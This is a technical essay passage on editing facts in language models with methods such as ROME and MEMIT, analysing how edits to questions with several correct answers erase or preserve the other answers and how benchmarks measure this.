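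Philosophers make a similar distinction. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992), in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, use "revision" for new information about an unchanging world and "update" for information about a change. They argue that the AGM postulates must be changed drastically to describe updates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a table that holds either a book or a magazine, but not both. Someone who learns that it holds a book can conclude that there is no magazine, but someone who learns that a person has just put a book there can't conclude this, because the magazine may already have been there. Adding dates to the sentences removes the confusion. Likewise, "Trump was president in 2018" and "Biden was president in 2022" are compatible, and learning the second gives no reason to forget the first.

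Yin and colleagues tested whether edited models keep this history. They took dated facts from YAGO, a knowledge base extracted largely from Wikipedia, and arranged them into 8,820 chains of successive objects across 13 relations. They started each chain at the latest fact that GPT-J could recall, then edited in the next one. After a single ROME edit, GPT-J correctly answered 99.99% of the dated questions about the new fact but only 2.41% of those about the old one. On questions with words such as "previous", it got 1.56% of the old facts right. MEMIT did no better on the old facts, scoring 2.22% on dated questions and 1.21% on those with words such as "previous". GPT-J had recalled the old facts before the edits, so most of these failures are probably real losses.

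These results concern objects that replace one another over time. The researchers used a heuristic to keep the periods in each chain from overlapping, so the benchmark excludes subjects with two objects at once. Yet its most common relation is the team an athlete plays for, and a footballer can play for a club and a national team in the same year. Dates alone don't determine which object an edit should replace, since a new club normally replaces the old club but not the national team.

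### When the other side has to change too

In symmetric relations such as sibling and twin city, (s, r, o) implies (o, r, s), so an edit to one subject also requires an edit to another. For example, adding Manila to Lyon's twin cities requires adding Lyon to Manila's, and removing Beirut from Lyon's requires removing Lyon from Beirut's.

The same change can be a different kind of edit for each city involved. Replacing Beirut with Manila in Lyon's list of twins is a replace for Lyon, an append for Manila and a remove for Beirut. A set replacement can affect more cities. If Lyon's twins change from {Beirut, Frankfurt, Milan} to {Manila}, Lyon must be removed from the answer sets of Beirut, Frankfurt and Milan and added to Manila's.

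Adding a sibling usually requires more changes than adding a twin city. Full siblings have the same parents, so a new brother for one child is a new brother for all of them. Adding him to a family of m children creates 2m triples, m with him as the subject and m with him as the object. This doesn't always hold for half-siblings, because two people can each share a parent with a third and have no parent in common. A new twin city doesn't require these extra changes, since Lyon's agreements with Beirut and Frankfurt don't make those two cities twins of each other.

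ROME doesn't write these reverse facts, because a question about Manila's twin cities uses Manila's key, not Lyon's. RippleEdits tests symmetry along with other logical consequences of an edit. In 2023, ROME on GPT-J passed 53.8% of these tests for randomly chosen facts and 5.5% for facts about popular subjects.

*OneEdit* (2024) handles the reverse direction with a knowledge graph, a database of triples that it keeps alongside the model. When a relation has a reverse, it records both (s, r, o) and the reverse triple in the graph, then edits both into the model. The reverse triple is (o, r, s) for a symmetric relation, but for parent and child it uses the opposite relation.

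The second edit, which adds Lyon to Manila's answer set, could displace Manila's other twin cities, just as the first could displace Frankfurt and Milan. A replacement also requires removing Lyon from Beirut's answer set. ROME has no direct way to do this because it searches for a value that makes a given object more probable.

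## How a language model holds several answers to one question

Researchers must decide what counts as a model knowing that Frankfurt or Milan is a twin city of Lyon before they can say that an edit removed that knowledge. When a question has one correct answer, they can check whether the model ranks it first. That check is not enough when a question has several correct answers, because only one can rank first and the model may still be able to produce the others.

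### Correct answers share the probability

A language model computes the probabilities for the next token from a single vector h, which its last layer produces at the end of the prompt. Every token v in the vocabulary also has an output vector w_v, which is the same in every context. The dot product z_v = w_v · h is the token's logit, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

P(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

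The model's next-token probabilities sum to 1, so correct answers compete with each other as well as with wrong ones. If a city has ten twin cities and the model gives them equal probability, none can have more than 10%. Names that begin with the same token, such as New York and New Orleans, compete only from the first token that differs.

The training loss compares the model's probabilities with how often each token follows a context in the data (Godey and Artzi, 2026, *Lost in Backpropagation*). If seven in ten texts that contain "Lyon's twin city is" continue with Beirut, the loss for that context is lowest when the model gives Beirut a probability of 70%, although Frankfurt is just as correct.

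The phrasing of a prompt also affects which answers a model gives. ProtoQA is a set of commonsense questions that each have many acceptable answers, such as "What do people usually do before they leave for work?" (43% shower, 30% breakfast). Its creators found that GPT-2 could produce such answers once they turned the question into an unfinished sentence. In *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025) vary a prompt's language and cultural cues and combine the responses, since some of a model's knowledge is specific to one language.

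### Threshold, samples or a list

Researchers can count an object as known if its probability exceeds a threshold, if it appears among several sampled answers, or if the model includes it when asked for a list. The table applies all three criteria to Lyon, using invented numbers. The model also gives some probability to Marseille, a wrong answer, and the remaining 11% to other words.

| City | Correct | Probability | Above a threshold of 10% | Chance of appearing in 20 samples | In a list of three |
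|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beirut | Yes | 70% | Yes | Over 99% | Yes |
| Frankfurt | Yes | 12% | Yes | 92% | Yes |
| Marseille | No | 5% | No | 64% | No |
| Milan | Yes | 2% | No | 33% | Yes |

Two twin cities pass the threshold and count as known. Lowering the threshold to admit Milan also admits Marseille, so no threshold gives the right set. *Extracting Multi-valued Relations from Language Models* (Singhania, Razniewski and Weikum, 2023) reports an F1 score of 49.5% with a separate threshold learned for each relation. F1 combines the share of accepted objects that are correct with the share of correct objects that are accepted, so even the learned thresholds missed many answers or let in many wrong ones.

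An object with probability P appears at least once in n independent samples with probability 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. Milan has a 33% chance of appearing in 20 samples and an 87% chance in 100, so the result depends on the number of samples. It also depends on the decoding settings. Top-k decoding, which *Foundations of Top-k Decoding for Language Models* (Noarov, Mallick and colleagues) analyzes, keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, so Milan could never appear with k = 2.

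Models also differ widely in how much their samples vary. *The One-Word Census* (2026) ranks 105 models by how far their one-word answers depart from those of other models. Even among the 15 least conventional models, the share of distinct answers in a run ranged from 19% for Llama 4 Scout to 71% for Hermes 4 70B. The number of distinct answers a model gives to a question therefore depends partly on how much it repeats itself in general.

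When a model is asked for a list, each answer depends on the ones before it, so "Beirut, Frankfurt" may make Milan more probable than it was on the singular question. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin and Fokkens, 2025) compared independent sampling with asking for several candidates in one pass, and the single pass produced more varied responses of similar quality. Using lists as the criterion also invites wrong answers, such as when a model that knows only two twin cities is asked for three. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which were not trained to follow instructions, need an unfinished list to continue.

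Under any of these criteria, a correct answer may be a guess. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, point out that a model might complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" just because the name sounds Swedish. Similarly, a model could guess someone's first language from their name but would have more trouble guessing their third.

### Can one vector produce several peaks?

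The Lyon example assumes that the output layer can give any chosen set of tokens a high probability at once. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) showed that if the vector h has D numbers, a table of logits for many contexts has a rank of at most D, however large the vocabulary is. Since D is usually much smaller than the vocabulary, the layer cannot produce some combinations of distributions across contexts.

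Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, worked out which words this can affect. In their example, a jester debates whether to bow to the woman or the king first, so the next word should be "woman" or "king". But output vectors tend to form parallelograms, in which king + woman = queen + man. Taking the dot product of both sides with h gives

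z_king + z_woman = z_queen + z_man

If "king" and "woman" both had higher logits than "queen" and "man", the left side would be larger than the right, so no h can make "king" and "woman" the top two words. If "king" and "woman" have equal logits, "queen" and "man" together get at least as much probability as "king" and "woman" together, because the exponential function is convex. Each correct word then gets at most 25%.

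Chang and McCallum's first theorem extends this to any group of words whose output vectors are linearly dependent and lie on one side of a hyperplane through the origin. Some subset of the group can never have positive logits that are all higher than the rest. In practice, output vectors satisfy such equations only approximately, so the subset's logits can all be slightly higher than the rest, and the second theorem limits the gap. If the error in the parallelogram has length at most 0.01 and h has length at most 20, "king" and "woman" cannot both have logits of 0.3 or more while "queen" and "man" stay below 0.2.

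Researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on 122,000 sentences that each leave two words possible, keeping the output vectors frozen, and tested it on new word pairs. In one sentence, a speaker who has visited Paris and Germany prefers one of them. The model assigned probabilities of 89.3% to Paris, 4.5% to France and 3.3% to Germany, so France, a wrong answer, outranked Germany, a correct one. The proposed remedy, multi-facet softmax, averages several softmax distributions computed from different vectors. With it, the probabilities were 54.4% for Paris, 38.9% for Germany and 6.4% for France.

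Paris and Germany are opposite corners of a parallelogram whose other corners are France and Berlin. On such diagonal pairs from the common-capitals group, the remedy lowered perplexity from 3.30 to 2.15. (Perplexity measures uncertainty about the right word, and an even guess between two words has a perplexity of 2.) On adjacent corners, it lowered perplexity only from 2.42 to 2.28. Correct answers to a factual question are usually of the same kind, like Paris and Berlin, which are adjacent corners. The diagonal results therefore probably overstate the problem for answer sets, although other linear dependencies could still cause trouble. On ProtoQA, whose questions have several answers, the gain was small. When ten answers were counted per question, the fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium matched the reference answers 45.4% of the time with the remedy and 45.0% without it, a difference within the standard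 errors.

Later work mostly weakens the case for a strict limit. *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) finds that the output layer noticeably hurts performance only when its rank falls below about 1,000. GPT-2 XL has 1,600 dimensions and GPT-J has 4,096. This finding doesn't directly answer Chang and McCallum, because an exact parallelogram causes the same problem at any width. Basri and Jacobs (2026) address the question more closely in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, proving that even an output layer with random weights can give accurate probabilities to a fairly large number of top tokens. Their tests on trained layers support this. In the toy experiment in *neural networks learn bloom filters*, a tiny network learned to spread its probability over a chosen set of tokens from a vocabulary much larger than its hidden dimension.

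A distribution that the output layer can express may still be hard to learn. Godey and Artzi found that the output layer lost 95–99% of the gradient's norm when passing the training signal back to the rest of the network in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3. They also trained a small transformer on an artificial language in which every sequence repeats one token. Suitable weights exist for any vocabulary size, but with 131,072 tokens the model failed to learn the pattern at every learning rate they tried, even though each token occurred about 300 times. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the bottleneck as a partial limit in practice. When a city has only a few twin cities, the output layer is probably not the main obstacle, and listing them reduces the difficulty further because the model computes a new h for each answer.

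### Promote, then suppress

To produce a list, a model must recall correct answers and avoid repeating those it has already given. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) studied how two open 32-layer models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, do both. They asked for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor, and discarded responses with a wrong item. They then examined each model just before it gave each answer. For example, when a model lists Ed Sheeran's songs, the first input ends at "1." and the next token is "Shape", from "Shape of You".

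The basic tool is early decoding, which treats a layer's contribution as if it were the final vector. The dot products of the vector that an attention or MLP layer adds at the last token with the output vectors give a logit for each possible output token. A high logit for "Shape" means the layer promotes that answer, and a negative one means the layer suppresses it.

At each of the three steps, the MLP outputs had positive logits for all three answers that the model lists, whether or not it had already given them. In deeper layers, attention and MLPs then lowered the logits of the answers already given, which left a new one with the highest logit. The experiment doesn't show whether the model also promotes a fourth correct city that it never names.

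Yan and Jia used two further methods to find out which earlier tokens drive each effect. Attention at the last token adds up contributions from all the tokens before it, so Token Lens keeps only the contributions from chosen tokens, such as the artist's name, and decodes their sum. This doesn't work for an MLP, which receives one combined vector and transforms it nonlinearly. For MLPs they used an attention knockout, which stops the last token from attending to the chosen tokens. If m is the MLP's normal output and m′ its output after the knockout, the effect on a token v is

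w_v · m − w_v · m′

A positive difference means the MLP uses the chosen tokens to promote v, and a negative one means it uses them to suppress v.

In the middle layers, attention mainly copies information about the subject to the last token. It also promotes the answers somewhat, most clearly around layer 25 and for cities. From the middle to the late layers, MLPs use the subject to raise the logits of all three answers. From about layer 28, attention suppresses the subject's own name, which would be a wrong answer.

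In the final layers, attention to earlier answers lowers those answers' logits, and MLPs strengthen this effect from around layer 27. MLPs also use the earlier answers to promote answers not yet given, though the earlier answers contribute less to this than the subject does. From layer 28, attention from the last token to itself raises the logits of all three answers, and the answer due next has the highest logit.

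Causal tracing, the noise test that Meng and colleagues used to locate facts, confirmed that both the subject and earlier answers affect the next answer. The effect of individual activations on the answer's probability peaked at about 0.55 or more for the subject and 0.54 or more for earlier answers. Most attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, contributed moderately to both promoting and suppressing answers, so the two processes may not be independent.

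Yan and Jia acknowledge that early decoding is less reliable in early layers, that they used one prompt template per model and dataset, and that they couldn't always distinguish a layer that recalls an answer from one that amplifies an answer already recalled. Suppression depends on context. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B, on sentences that call for repeating an earlier item. The models generally repeated the item in these sentences and avoided repetition in control sentences.

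### What the mechanism implies for an edit

Yan and Jia studied unedited models, so any implications for editing are inferred. When a model lists several answers, it uses the subject's representation and the answers it has already given, which it suppresses to avoid repeating them. ROME, however, optimizes its value vector for a single first answer.

ROME changes an MLP's output at the subject's last token. In causal tracing, list answers depended on early MLP layers at the subject, so an edit there could affect every item. If the new output supports Manila but no longer carries the information that led to Frankfurt and Milan, those later items lose much of their support. They might keep some of it, because late MLPs at the sequence's last token also promote answers, and ROME leaves their weights unchanged.

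Once the edited model has listed Manila, that name can affect the answers that follow. In an unedited model, "Beirut" probably helps promote Lyon's other twin cities. "Manila" may do this less well, because the model never saw Manila paired with Lyon in training. The model could also list Manila twice if the edit has raised Manila's logit so far above its usual range that ordinary suppression of earlier answers doesn't bring it below the others.

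If suppression does work, an answer with a low probability of coming first can still have a good chance of coming second. Suppose the edit gives Manila 98%, Frankfurt 1% and wrong cities the remaining 1%. Removing Manila and rescaling the rest gives Frankfurt a 50% chance of coming second. If the edit had left Frankfurt only 0.1% and the wrong cities 1.9%, Manila would still have 98%, but Frankfurt's chance of coming second would be 5%.

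## Why writing one answer can displace the others

An edit that adds one answer can lower the probability of the other correct answers for three reasons. The probabilities for a prompt must sum to 1, so raising one answer leaves less for the rest. The edit may also raise wrong answers that resemble the new one, which leaves even less. Finally, all facts about a subject share a key, so the new value replaces whatever the layer returned for that key before.

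Suppose Ana speaks English, French, Spanish and German but not Dutch. A model completes the prompt "Ana speaks" with the probabilities in the third column below, and the remaining 22% goes to other words. An append then raises the probability of German to 96%. The last two columns show two possible results. All the numbers are invented.

| Language | Correct | Before the edit | Only German's logit rises | Dutch's logit rises too |
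|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | 40% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| French | Yes | 25% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Spanish | Yes | 10% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| German | Yes | 2% | 96% | 96% |
| Dutch | No | 1% | 0.04% | 0.7% |

### Lower probabilities in the same order

If the edit changes only German's logit, the probability of every other word shrinks by the same factor. Together the other words had 98% before the edit and have 4% after it, so the factor is 0.04/0.98, about 0.041. English is still more probable than French, French is still more probable than Spanish, and Spanish is still ten times as probable as Dutch.

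Whether the model has lost English then depends on the criterion. With a probability threshold of 10%, English, French and Spanish all count as lost. The chance that English appears at least once in 20 samples falls from over 99% to 28%. But the edit hardly affects the model's ability to list several languages. If the model doesn't repeat German, the probability that its next answer is English is 41%, compared with 26% for French and 10% for Spanish.

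How far the other answers drop depends on how far the edit raises German. At 29%, German would equal English, and any further rise would pass CounterFact's efficacy test with English as the old answer. French would still have 18% and Spanish 7%. But ROME's search normally continues until the new object has roughly 95%. That target is reasonable for a date of birth, which has only one correct answer, but for an append it causes most of the drop, rather than the addition itself.

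### A wrong answer can move up

In practice an edit changes many logits at once. Write d_a for the change in the logit of word a, and P′ for the probabilities after the edit. The softmax formula then gives, for any two words a and b,

P′(a) / P′(b) = P(a) / P(b) × exp(d_a − d_b)

Spanish starts out ten times as probable as Dutch, so Dutch overtakes it if Dutch's logit rises by more than ln 10 ≈ 2.3 relative to Spanish's. In the last column of the table, Dutch's logit rises by 3 and German's by about 7.2, while the others don't change. Asking for a list doesn't fix this, because after naming German, the model would name Dutch next with a probability of 17% and Spanish with 9%.

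Dutch's score can rise because its output vector overlaps with German's. To favor German, the edit moves the final vector h in a direction that agrees with German's output vector, which also raises the score of any other word whose output vector points partly the same way. Some of these words may be correct answers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, built a dataset on the premise that an edited model more readily produces objects close in meaning to the new one. On their account, an edit can strengthen other correct answers near its target and neglects those further away. The same reasoning applies to wrong answers near the target, such as Dutch.

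ROME's loss does nothing to prevent an edit from changing the order of the other answers. Its first term depends only on the probability of the new object, so two value vectors that both give German a probability of 96% have the same first term, whether the other 4% goes mostly to English or mostly to Dutch.

The loss even works against the strongest co-held answers. The derivative of −log P(German) with respect to another word's logit is that word's own probability. At the start of the search, the gradient therefore presses English down 40 times as hard as Dutch. If all output vectors were perpendicular and equally long, small steps of this kind would narrow the gaps between the other words without reversing their order. Because real output vectors overlap, reversals are possible. (This describes the gradient at the output layer. ROME follows it further back, to the MLP output at the subject's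 last token, and the layers in between can change the picture.)

The Kullback–Leibler term in the loss limits changes to the model's predictions for a different prompt, "Ana is a", which a model is more likely to complete with a profession than with a language. The term constrains the trial vector as a whole, so it gives the other correct answers some indirect protection, but two vectors can produce the same predictions for "Ana is a" and still rank Spanish and Dutch differently. This protection is probably weaker on GPT-J, where the term has a far smaller weight than on GPT-2 XL. The MEMIT objective published by Meng and colleagues has no such term, although *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) lists a coefficient for one among the MEMIT settings for GPT-J.

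Moving the term to the prompt "Ana speaks" would not help, because it would penalize the increase in German's probability that the edit is meant to produce. A better term would leave German out, rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and measure the divergence between these distributions before and after the edit. In the example, this divergence is 0 if only German's logit rises and about 0.34 if Dutch's rises too.

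### Two edits with one key

English, French and Spanish also lose the edited layer's support unless the new value v keeps enough of the old output Wk.

Two edits in a row make the problem easier to see. Suppose the first adds German, with value v₁, and the second adds Portuguese, with value v₂. Both use the key k, because both are about Ana. With u = C⁻¹k, the two updates are

W′ = W + (v₁ − Wk) uᵀ / (uᵀk)

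W″ = W′ + (v₂ − W′k) uᵀ / (uᵀk)

The first update ensures that W′k = v₁. Substituting this into the second line and adding up the changes gives

W″ = W + (v₂ − Wk) uᵀ / (uᵀk), and so W″k = v₂

The value v₁ no longer appears, so for a given v₂ the final matrix is exactly the one that a single edit with v₂ would have produced from the original model. The first edit can affect that matrix only by influencing the choice of v₂.

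The first edit probably has some influence on the value chosen for the second. Meng and colleagues' formula for the value does not include the layer's present output, but the released code starts the search at that output and looks for a change δ to add to it. It also penalizes large changes and caps their length. When the second edit begins, the present output is v₁, so v₂ = v₁ + δ. The search stops as soon as Portuguese is probable enough, which may leave part of what supported German in place.

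The gradient has the opposite effect, though. German now has 96% of the probability, so the first step of the new search pushes it down harder than any other word. Researchers can't work out algebraically how much probability German keeps after that, so they have to measure it.

In one case, the cap ensures that part of the old state remains. For MEMIT on GPT-J, Meng and colleagues limit the change to three quarters of the length of the hidden state at the subject's last token. At least a quarter of that length therefore remains in the original direction, but the model may still be unable to recover the old answers from it.

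The derivation assumes that ROME uses one key throughout, which the original code doesn't do. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that it combines two, the average k over random prefixes and the key k° from the plain prompt:

W′ = W + (v − Wk°)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk°)

Multiplying by k° gives W′k° = v. If both edits use the same k and k°, the earlier argument also holds with k° in place of k, and the result again does not depend on v₁.

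Mixing the keys does cause trouble elsewhere. The denominator is always positive with one key, but with two it can come close to zero, which makes the update very large. This is probably why single ROME edits sometimes destroyed a model, a problem Gupta and colleagues traced to the mismatch. When they made 5,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J one after another, efficacy was 62.4% with the original code and 97.9% with the averaged key used throughout. So part of ROME's poor record with many edits comes from its code rather than its design.

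Keys match exactly only if the same text comes before the subject. "Ana speaks" and "Ana's languages include" give the same plain-prompt key, while "The languages spoken by Ana are" gives a different one. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* found that ROME and MEMIT edits to one relation of a subject disturbed earlier edits to the subject's other relations.

### The Coverage Edit test

Li and colleagues measured how a second edit affects the first. In their Coverage Edit test, one edit changes the object for a given subject and relation from o₁ to o₂, and the next changes it from o₂ to o₃. They ran the test on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with facts from Wikidata, and used it as a reference point for harder cases in which two edits conflict only through a logical rule.

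They report two scores. The conflict score is the share of cases in which o₃ ends up more probable than o₂. The conflict magnitude is the share of o₂'s probability that the second edit removes:

CM = (P₁(o₂) − P₂(o₂)) / P₁(o₂)

Here P₁ is the model after the first edit and P₂ is the model after both edits. A magnitude of 100% means that o₂ has no probability left after both edits.

| Model and editor | Conflict score (%) | Conflict magnitude (%) |
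|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning | 78.88 | 70.86 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEND | 91.04 | 60.01 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 99.76 | 96.92 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 83.88 | 32.29 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 100.0 | 99.90 |
| GPT-J, MEND | 95.88 | 82.41 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.80 | 94.25 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.64 | 88.91 |

Li and colleagues count a high magnitude as success, because a reliable method should keep only the latest change. That is right for a birthplace that someone corrects twice. But if the edits add German and then Portuguese to Ana's languages, a high magnitude is a failure, because both languages should remain. With ROME's magnitude on GPT-2 XL, the probability of German would fall from 96% to about 3%.

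But these scores don't show which cause is responsible. If o₂ reaches 96% after the first edit and o₃ reaches 96% after the second, at most 4% is left for o₂. The magnitude must be at least 95.8% (1 − 0.04/0.96), even if the second edit changes only the logit of o₃. ROME's 96.92% and 94.25% are close to this figure, so the limit on total probability could explain nearly all the loss. To find out whether the second edit has also erased the first, one would have to check whether o₂ still ranks above wrong answers or still appears when the model lists answers.

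MEMIT's 32.29% on GPT-2 XL doesn't show that it keeps both answers, because many first edits may never have made o₂ probable, leaving little for a second edit to remove. In the same experiments, only 79.24% of MEMIT's single edits on that model succeeded, compared with 99.96% for ROME. On GPT-J, where all of MEMIT's single edits succeeded, its magnitude is much closer to ROME's.

### Several answers in one MEMIT batch

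A later edit can overwrite an earlier one. A method that requires exact values cannot avoid this by adding German and Portuguese together, because W′k cannot equal both v₁ and v₂. EMMET, a method from *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* that extends ROME's exact condition to batches, has the same problem.

MEMIT minimizes a squared error instead. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains that exact conditions for thousands of facts would probably conflict or badly damage the model. For facts with identical keys, the least-squares solution is a compromise, which follows from MEMIT's update

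Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C here is the matrix for old keys, written C₀ in the earlier account of MEMIT. Suppose the batch contains n requests with the same key k, and let rᵢ = vᵢ − Wk be the change that request i requires. Every column of K₁ is k, so K₁K₁ᵀ = n kkᵀ. The product R K₁ᵀ is the sum of the rᵢ times kᵀ, or n r̄ kᵀ, where r̄ is their mean. The layer's output for k therefore changes by

Δk = n r̄ kᵀ (C + n kkᵀ)⁻¹ k

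Now let a = kᵀC⁻¹k, a positive number that is large when the key is unusual compared with the old ones. The Sherman–Morrison formula, a standard rule for inverting a matrix after a rank-one change, gives (C + n kkᵀ)⁻¹k = C⁻¹k / (1 + na). Hence

Δk = r̄ × na / (1 + na)

When n requests share a key k, the edit moves the output toward the mean of the requested values, and it gets closer to the mean as n grows. How close it gets also depends on a = kᵀC⁻¹k, which can be estimated roughly from MEMIT's settings on GPT-J. There, C is 15,000 times the average of kkᵀ over sampled text and each key has 16,384 entries, so a averages 16,384/15,000, or about 1.1, over that sample. With a = 1.1, one layer makes about half of the requested change for a single request. It moves the output 69% of the way to the mean for two requests and 92% for ten.

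MEMIT edits several layers, and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that it recomputes the keys and the remaining gap to the targets after each one. The targets still conflict, however. If the prompts are identical up to the subject's last token, they share the same keys and current hidden states in every layer, so each layer's edit moves the hidden state toward the same mean of the targets.

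Averaging two values need not give a bad result when the relation is the same. Suppose German and Portuguese both start at 2%, and either edit alone would raise its own language's logit by about 7.1, enough to reach 96%. If the layer moves all the way to the mean and each logit rises by half as much, both languages end at 29% and English keeps 17%. With ten new languages that each start at 2%, each logit would rise by only 0.7, and each language would end at 3.4%, barely above where it started. A real network doesn't respond this evenly, so these numbers show only the direction of the effect.

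The original MEMIT experiments contain no such case, because Meng and colleagues filtered the conflicting records out of CounterFact beforehand.

### One value for the whole group

Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, tested batches of edits that share a subject but have different relations. The layer can return only one output for one input, so these edits conflict, a problem they call key collision. They took 100 relations that apply to people from Wikidata, with one object for each, and made two datasets. In the first, all 100 facts are about John Smith. The second has the same relations and objects, but a different subject for each fact. Every editing sentence begins with the subject's name, as in "John Smith's doctoral advisor is Dennis W. Sciama", so the keys in the first dataset are identical.

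MEMIT's success rate on the John Smith facts fell sharply at a batch size of two and was below 50% at ten. With distinct subjects, it stayed close to 100% up to a batch size of 100. Fine-tuning scored about the same on both datasets, which supports the diagnosis, because fine-tuning doesn't compute a separate value for each key.

They also varied the distance between keys on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, and found that the success rate was lower when the keys were closer together. With the wording "The name of the doctoral advisor of John Smith is", the relation comes before the subject, and the keys for John Smith are 10.5 apart on average instead of 0. Keys for different subjects are about 26 apart.

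The proposed fix, MEMIT-Merge, computes one value for all facts in the batch that share a subject. It looks for the vector v that minimizes

Σⱼ −log P_v(oⱼ | p(s, rⱼ))

All n requests then have the same target output, so the mean equals that output and the conflict disappears. The table shows success rates at a batch size of 100.

| Model | MEMIT, distinct subjects | MEMIT, same subject | MEMIT-Merge, same subject |
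|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 100% | 30% | 55% |
| GPT-J | 100% | 27% | 51% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 99% | 38% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 99% | 31% | 67% |

The success rate reported in the abstract is over 90% for MEMIT-Merge and around 50% for MEMIT. At a batch size of 100, MEMIT-Merge falls well short of 90%, possibly because one vector has to encode 100 unrelated facts. Rewording the sentences lowers its success rate further, to between 32% and 44%, compared with 21% to 29% for MEMIT. When the subjects are distinct, the two methods perform almost identically.

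Both methods left at least 98% of the unrelated facts unchanged in the John Smith batches. Dong and colleagues suspect that MEMIT scored high here because few of its edits succeeded. The check also covers only facts about other subjects, such as the capital of America or someone else's father, so it would not detect damage to other facts about John Smith.

None of these experiments tests several answers to one question, because each of the 100 facts has a different relation. When the relations differ, each term in the sum has its own prompt, and a single value could in principle make all the terms close to zero. The later layers would extract the advisor from that value for one question and the father for another.

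When the relation and the prompt are the same, the loss terms for different objects compete, because the objects' probabilities sum to at most 1. The total loss for n objects is lowest when each has a probability of 1/n. For German and Portuguese, this is 50% each, with an average loss of 0.69, far above ROME's stopping point of 0.05. At most one of them could pass a test that requires it to be the most probable answer.

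Splitting probability evenly between the new languages is better than having one overwrite the other, but it leaves none for English, French and Spanish. The merged objective could therefore harm unlisted answers more than simple averaging, which left English with 17% in the earlier example. To protect these answers, the requester would have to include them in the group. With English, French, Spanish and German as the four objects, the loss is lowest when each has 25%. All four would then be more probable than Dutch, but the model would no longer favor English over Spanish as it did before the edit.

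## Preservation: can the model still give the other answers?

After an edit, the other correct answers can have almost no probability on the original prompt, yet the model may still give them when a question rules out the new answer. Cohen and colleagues tested this in RippleEdits (2023). In one example, they edit the model to make Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of Prince, then ask it for a sibling other than Carminowe, and "Tyka Nelson" is a correct answer. The test doesn't measure how probable her name is on the ordinary question, or whether it still outranks wrong names.

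### Asking for an answer other than the new one

Each relation has a template for the test query, such as "The award received by X which is not Y is", where X is the subject and Y is the new object. The model continues this text with at most 20 tokens. The answer counts as correct if the continuation contains a name or alias of at least one old object.

Cohen and colleagues score a test query only if the model answered it correctly before the edit and the edit worked, meaning that the model gives the new object when asked for it. A failure therefore reflects a change in the model's behavior, not a fact it lacked before the edit. But they apply these filters separately to each model and method, so two scores may be based on different questions.

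RippleEdits has three subsets: the 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 false edits for random subjects, and 1,000 false edits for popular subjects. The table compares MEMIT on GPT-2 XL with in-context editing, which states the new fact in the prompt, on GPT-3.

| Subset | Preservation queries before filtering | GPT-2 XL, queries left (estimate) | GPT-2 XL with MEMIT, score | GPT-3, queries left (estimate) | GPT-3 with in-context editing, score |
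|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent | 1,200 | 150 | 100% | 270 | 100% |
| Random | 400 | 90 | 20% | 220 | 100% |
| Popular | 500 | 260 | 100% | 310 | 100% |

RippleEdits has only 0.4 to 0.6 preservation queries per edit, out of about 19 to 27 queries in total. The estimates multiply the number of preservation queries per edit by the number of edits that passed the filter and by the share of all queries that passed. (For GPT-2 XL, the number of edits is an average over ROME, MEMIT and MEND.) They assume that preservation queries pass as often as the others. The true numbers could be much lower, because a model has to handle the words "which is not" to answer preservation queries.

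MEMIT's 20% could therefore be quite precise or very rough. If it comes from 18 correct answers in 90, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 30%. If it comes from two in ten, it runs from about 3% to 56%. Even with ten queries in each subset, chance would rarely produce a gap as large as the one between 20% and 100%.

The cause of the gap is less clear. Averaged over ROME, MEMIT and MEND, GPT-2 XL also preserved more answers for popular subjects than for random ones, and Cohen and colleagues conclude that correct knowledge is easier to retain for popular subjects. But popularity doesn't explain MEMIT's perfect score on recent edits. The Wikipedia pages for the subjects of those edits get about 190 views a day, closer to the 68 for random subjects than to the 7,377 for popular ones. The new objects in the recent subset are unusually well known, with about six times as many links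 from other Wikipedia pages as those in the random subset. If the old objects are similarly well known, a model may be more likely to name one of them, perhaps by guessing.

### One match is enough

A model passes the test if it names one old answer, even if it has lost all the others. Suppose a model knows four old answers for a subject, and an edit erases each one independently with a probability of 50%. At least one answer survives in 94% of cases (1 − 0.5⁴), so a model that always names a surviving answer scores 94% despite losing half its answers on average. With only one old answer, the score would be 50%. A high score is therefore weaker evidence that the old answers were preserved for relations with many answers, such as awards received, than for relations with few.

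The Preservation rule also accepts an answer that the edit was supposed to replace. The random and popular edits replace a true object with a false one, but the test treats them as if they added the false object and kept the true one.
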